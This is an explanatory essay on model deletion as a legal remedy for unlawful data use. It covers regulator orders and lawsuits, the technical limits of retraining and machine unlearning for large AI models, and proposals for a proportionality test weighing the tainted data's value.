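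South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, went further than most in January 2025, when it ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model. The model scored how likely users of the Korean service Kakao Pay were to have enough money to pay. Kakao Pay had sent Alipay the users' data without their consent, so the order is data-based, like Everalbum's. It shows that the remedy is also available outside the United States.

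Texas sought model deletion from Meta in a lawsuit under the state's biometric privacy law. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, and the settlement did not require deletion. One case can't show why, but an authority that can obtain a very large payment, as Texas could and the FTC often can't, may be more willing to give up deletion in negotiations. Private plaintiffs have also asked courts to order model deletion, including the *New York Times* in its copyright suit against OpenAI.

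### The FTC's position since 2025

The latest orders on Wilf-Townsend's list, against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, date from 13 January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office. The FTC has since become less enthusiastic about deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador, speaking at a conference on 30 March 2026, placed deleting data and algorithms among "the more extreme measures". He also said that no option had been ruled out and that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". The FTC has therefore not renounced deletion, but companies have less reason to expect it than they did under Khan.

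The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. It alleged that OkCupid had broken its privacy promises by giving another company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other information, without restricting their use. OkCupid's founders had invested in the company that received the data. The settlement bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but requires no payment or deletion. The commissioners approved it 2-0.

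Clarifai, a facial recognition company, received OkCupid users' photos in 2014 and trained models on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. It could still have tried the approach it took with Rite Aid and required OkCupid to tell Clarifai to delete the photos and everything derived from them.

PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Publicity and political pressure may therefore have led to deletions that the settlement did not require. But Clarifai had held the photos for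 about twelve years by then, and it has not said how long it used the models.

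## Whether deletion can work for large AI models

A company that keeps a large AI model on its own servers can delete it as easily as a small one. Removing the influence of one data source while keeping the rest of the model is much harder. For most existing models, the only dependable way is to retrain without that data, which can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator or court may therefore have to choose between destroying a model that many people rely on and letting the company keep part of what it gained from the violation.

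### Deletion, retraining and unlearning

Suppose a developer trains a language model on billions of documents, and a regulator later finds that 500 of them are private messages the developer obtained unlawfully from one website. The developer could delete the model, remove the messages and train a new model on the remaining documents, or try to alter the existing model so that it behaves as though it had never processed the messages. Computer scientists call this last option machine unlearning. The FTC's orders require companies to delete the model rather than alter it.

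To comply with such an order, the developer has to know which models it trained on the messages and where it stores those models. It doesn't have to find all 500 messages, because the orders' wording requires deleting a model trained on even one of them.

Retraining requires much better records, because the developer has to find every copy of every message, including copies in other datasets. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that developers tend not to organise training data by source, and that even a perfect search tool would leave awkward decisions about what to remove. For example, if a woman wants her pictures removed from an image generator's training data, the developer has to decide whether to also remove family photos that include her, or street scenes in which she walks past.

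The developer then has to pay for the training. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The new model may also behave differently on questions unrelated to the messages. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI Model Disgorgement* that such differences can disrupt software built around the old model.

Unlearning would avoid most of that cost, but a model doesn't store each message in a separate place. Training on one message changes many weights slightly, and those changes affect what the model learns from every later document, so the developer can't simply subtract the message afterwards. Some methods estimate how much a document influenced the model and try to reverse it, but Achille and colleagues report that these estimates fail in large networks.

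### Copies and descendants

Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. An order that covered only the finished model would leave the checkpoints intact. Checkpoints could also make compliance cheaper. *Position* recommends resuming training on clean data from a checkpoint saved before the developer used the tainted data.

This saves a lot of money if the model processed the messages near the end of training. But if the developer shuffled its documents and the model processed each one once, the earliest of the 500 messages would appear, on average, about 0.2% of the way through training. The developer would then have to repeat nearly all of the work.

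Other models may be built from the tainted one. A developer or customer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular job. The fine-tuned version starts from weights that the messages helped to set, so "in whole or in part", read literally, would cover it. A developer can also distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate its outputs. The orders are as unclear about the smaller model as they are about a new face recogniser trained with an old one's help. To trace all these models, a developer would need to record each model's training data, the model it started from, and any model whose outputs helped to train it.

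Deletion largely stops working once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama. A court could order Meta to delete its own copy, but court orders normally bind only the parties to a case, and other people hold millions of copies. Rite Aid had to contact the companies that received its images, but Meta could hardly contact everyone who has a copy of Llama. Wilf-Townsend is unsure how a court should weigh this. A deletion order might do little for the people harmed, but refusing one could reward a company for spreading the harm.

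### Training in separate compartments

A developer can prepare for deletion before it starts training. Achille and colleagues, who worked for Amazon's cloud business, call one such approach compartmentalization. The developer splits its data into separate parts, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by averaging them. When it has to remove a record, it drops or retrains only the small model that used the record. Unlike unlearning, this guarantees that the record has no remaining influence.

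How much work this saves depends on how many records the developer has to remove. If a developer splits its data at random into 100 equal parts and trains a sub-model on each, there is a 99% chance that a particular sub-model didn't use a given record. If the developer has to remove 10 records, the chance that a sub-model used none of them is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so about 10 of the 100 sub-models need retraining on average. If it has to remove 500 records, the chance falls to 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so on average more than 99 of the 100 need retraining.

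The FTC's deletion cases have typically involved data from thousands or millions of people, so random splitting would have helped very little. It would be better for the developer to keep all the data from one source together. If all 500 messages were in one part, it could drop one sub-model and keep the other 99. But it would have to guess in advance which sources' data it might have to delete. Achille and colleagues warn that a sub-model trained on only one kind of data will be biased towards it, and that combining many such models is likely to give poor results.

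Even with well-chosen compartments, each sub-model learns from less data, so the whole system tends to be less accurate. It also costs more to run. Achille and colleagues reproduce results from seven image classification tasks. Compartments cut the time needed to remove a record to as little as 0.3% of full retraining time, but the system made more errors than a model trained on all the data at once. Developers also can't add compartments to a finished model. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained without compartments.

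Developers can also prepare for deletion requests with differential privacy, adding random noise during training so that no small piece of data noticeably changes the result. If one person later objects, there is almost nothing to remove. But the guarantee weakens as the number of records to be removed grows, so the method suits a single person's request better than a case about millions of users. According to Achille and colleagues, it can also make a model less accurate on rare subjects and under-represented groups. As of 2023, nobody had tested the method on the largest generative models.

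### What unlearning achieves

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that "unlearning" is used for two different goals: removing the influence of data from a model's weights, and suppressing unwanted outputs, for example by training the model to avoid them or filtering them out. Most unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress outputs.

Suppression leaves the benefit of the data in the model. If a company used people's messages without their consent, a filter that stops the model from quoting those messages does nothing about the violation, because the company still has a model that they helped improve. The company may even have to keep the messages so that the filter can recognise them.

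Removal has the opposite weakness, because even a model trained from scratch without certain data can produce output very similar to that data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photos of the character. A language model might likewise infer a person's illness from data about similar people and a few details a user types in.

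A regulator therefore has to decide which problem it is trying to fix. If the problem is that data was used without consent, retraining without that data may be enough, even if the new model can infer some of the same facts from lawful sources. If the problem is that the model reveals private information, a good filter might protect people better than retraining.

The paper by Bogen and colleagues mostly argues about what these methods can do in principle, and a single example, the cartoon mouse, doesn't show how often they fail. But test results also give reason for doubt. In 2024 Weijia Shi and colleagues tested unlearning on language models with a benchmark called MUSE. Wilf-Townsend reports that the methods generally didn't prevent privacy leaks as well as data owners would expect, and could make the models worse at other things. Bogen and colleagues expect the methods to improve but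 doubt that they will ever deliver full legal compliance. They want courts and regulators to judge unlearning as a reasonable best effort, not as a guarantee.

*Position*, which is mainly about copyright, argues that even perfect unlearning would not remove a developer's liability. If the developer broke the law by copying the works, nothing it does to the model later undoes that. This is a good reason not to treat unlearning as a defence. But deleting the model would not undo the copying either, so the argument doesn't settle what a court should order once it has found a developer liable.

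### The "no bad bytes" rule

The FTC's usual wording makes no exception for a model that the tainted data barely affected. Even if a developer used differential privacy to prove that 500 messages had almost no influence on its model, it would still have to delete the model. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and considers it the remedy's main flaw.

He thinks the rule was arguably reasonable in the FTC's cases so far. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, for example, seem to have built specialised tools largely from the data at issue. With large language models, the data at issue may be a tiny share of the total. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.2 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that. If it had been unlawful to use Shakespeare, or even a single 500-word blog post, the rule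 would require deleting the whole model, including its ability to write software.

Such a rule would also distort settlements. Suppose a blogger who has lost $1,000 has a 1% chance of getting a court to destroy a model worth $1 billion. The developer faces an expected loss of $10 million, so it might pay the blogger thousands of times the blogger's loss to settle. Wilf-Townsend thinks a public agency might use this power with restraint, but sees little reason for private plaintiffs to do so.

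Under his alternative, a court would first estimate roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. If the share is small, the court should consider how culpable the company was and compare the harm from keeping the model with the harm from deleting it. It should also consider whether a less drastic remedy would work, such as a filter, further training, or a fee for each infringing output.

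Wilf-Townsend compares ordering a company to delete a model to ordering the removal of a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make its owner pay if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know about the intrusion. A company that knowingly misused data, or whose model keeps exposing private information, could still lose the model under his test even if the data contributed little to its value.

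In Jotwell, Kaminski objects that this valuation step could undo some of the remedy's main benefits. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on the harm. Wilf-Townsend answers that a court needs only a rough idea of the value. For example, it can tell that John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* adds little to GPT-4 without calculating the amount.

That is convincing for one novel, but the amount of data can be a poor guide to its value. *Position* cites research suggesting that a model's performance depends disproportionately on a small amount of high-quality material, such as professional journalism. Fine-tuning on a few thousand medical records might also turn a general model into a valuable diagnostic tool. In that case, though, a court could order the company to delete the fine-tuned version and leave the general model alone.

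The test could also miss many small violations that add up to a large one. If a developer unlawfully took every document from a different person, no one could show that their own document mattered much, even though the whole model would depend on unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend suggests that the people affected sue as a group. An FTC case could also cover all of the data at once.

### Users who did nothing wrong

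Companies often build products on another company's large general-purpose model, called a foundation model. According to Kaminski's account in Jotwell, Christina Lee argues that deleting such a model may harm many people who had nothing to do with the violation and have little effect on the wrongdoer. Suppose a data broker collects medical records illegally and sells them to a developer that believes they are lawful. If a regulator makes the developer delete its model, a hospital loses the software it uses that depends on the model, while the broker keeps the money from the sale.

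Lee points to product recalls as a more flexible approach. A recall can begin with a warning label or a minor repair, and regulators can stop production and require refunds if the danger is serious. Lee accepts that deletion may be justified when the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but thinks many cases will not meet that standard.

The main reply is that without deletion, a company would keep the benefit of its violation, which was the remedy's original rationale. *Position* adds that a developer that skips licensing also reaches the market sooner, and keeps this lead even after deleting the source files. Protecting innocent users could make this worse. If a model became harder to delete as more people depended on it, developers would have a reason to grow quickly and deal with the law later.

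This is a strong objection to deleting only the data, but deleting the model isn't always the only alternative. A court that can award money could make the developer pay the licensing costs it avoided and let the hospital keep its software. The FTC has a harder choice because it often can't obtain money for a first violation of Section 5, but it could at least give customers time to switch to another model. The deadlines in its best-known orders, ninety days at most, might be too short for a hospital.

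Jeremy Straub, whom Wilf-Townsend cites, proposed releasing the algorithms and data to the public instead of destroying them. Users would keep access to the algorithms and the company would lose its exclusive advantage, but people whose private messages were in the data would be harmed further because those messages would become public.

### Attempts to reach large models

None of the deletion orders described in Wilf-Townsend's 2025 article or Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) singles out a large general-purpose model. The FTC's orders cover models built from particular companies' data, and South Korea's order against Alipay covered a specialised scoring model. No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend published his article.

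In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's national privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024. According to Lee, the Board said that regulators could, depending on the circumstances, order the erasure of an AI model if personal data was used unlawfully to develop it. The opinion is guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and did not order any company to delete anything.

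The same law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but Bogen and colleagues think it would probably be extreme to read that right as requiring an entire model to be deleted at one person's request. How the right applies to trained models is still in dispute. The EU's AI Act separately allows AI systems that break its rules to be withdrawn or recalled, which is closer to use-based disgorgement.

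U.S. copyright law has the most specific wording. Under Section 503 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 503), a court "may order the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of articles that can be used to make unlawful copies. The *New York Times* relied on this section when it asked a court to destroy all of OpenAI's GPT models that incorporate its work, along with the training sets. According to Wilf-Townsend, the section plausibly covers a model that can reproduce its training data nearly word for word, but it is harder to see how it would cover one that can't.

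Even if the section applies, the word "may" leaves the decision to the judge. The plaintiff would have to show an injury that money can't adequately repair, and the judge would weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. The judge would therefore have wide discretion to refuse to order the deletion of a model that many people use. By February 2024, the law professor Pamela Samuelson had counted sixteen copyright complaints against generative AI companies, and the plaintiffs in four of them had asked for models to be destroyed.

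The lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI combines data-based and use-based disgorgement. In an amended complaint from November 2024, a mother who blames the company's chatbot for her son's suicide asked for the company's models to be deleted. According to Lee, she alleges both that the company trained its models on her son's most intimate personal data and that the chatbot was dangerous in reasonably foreseeable use.

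The claim about data would be harder to support under Wilf-Townsend's test because one teenage boy's conversations probably contributed very little to the models' value. The claim about danger doesn't depend on how much they contributed. If a chatbot is dangerous to teenagers, retraining it without those conversations would not make it safe. The company would have to change the chatbot's behavior or withdraw it.
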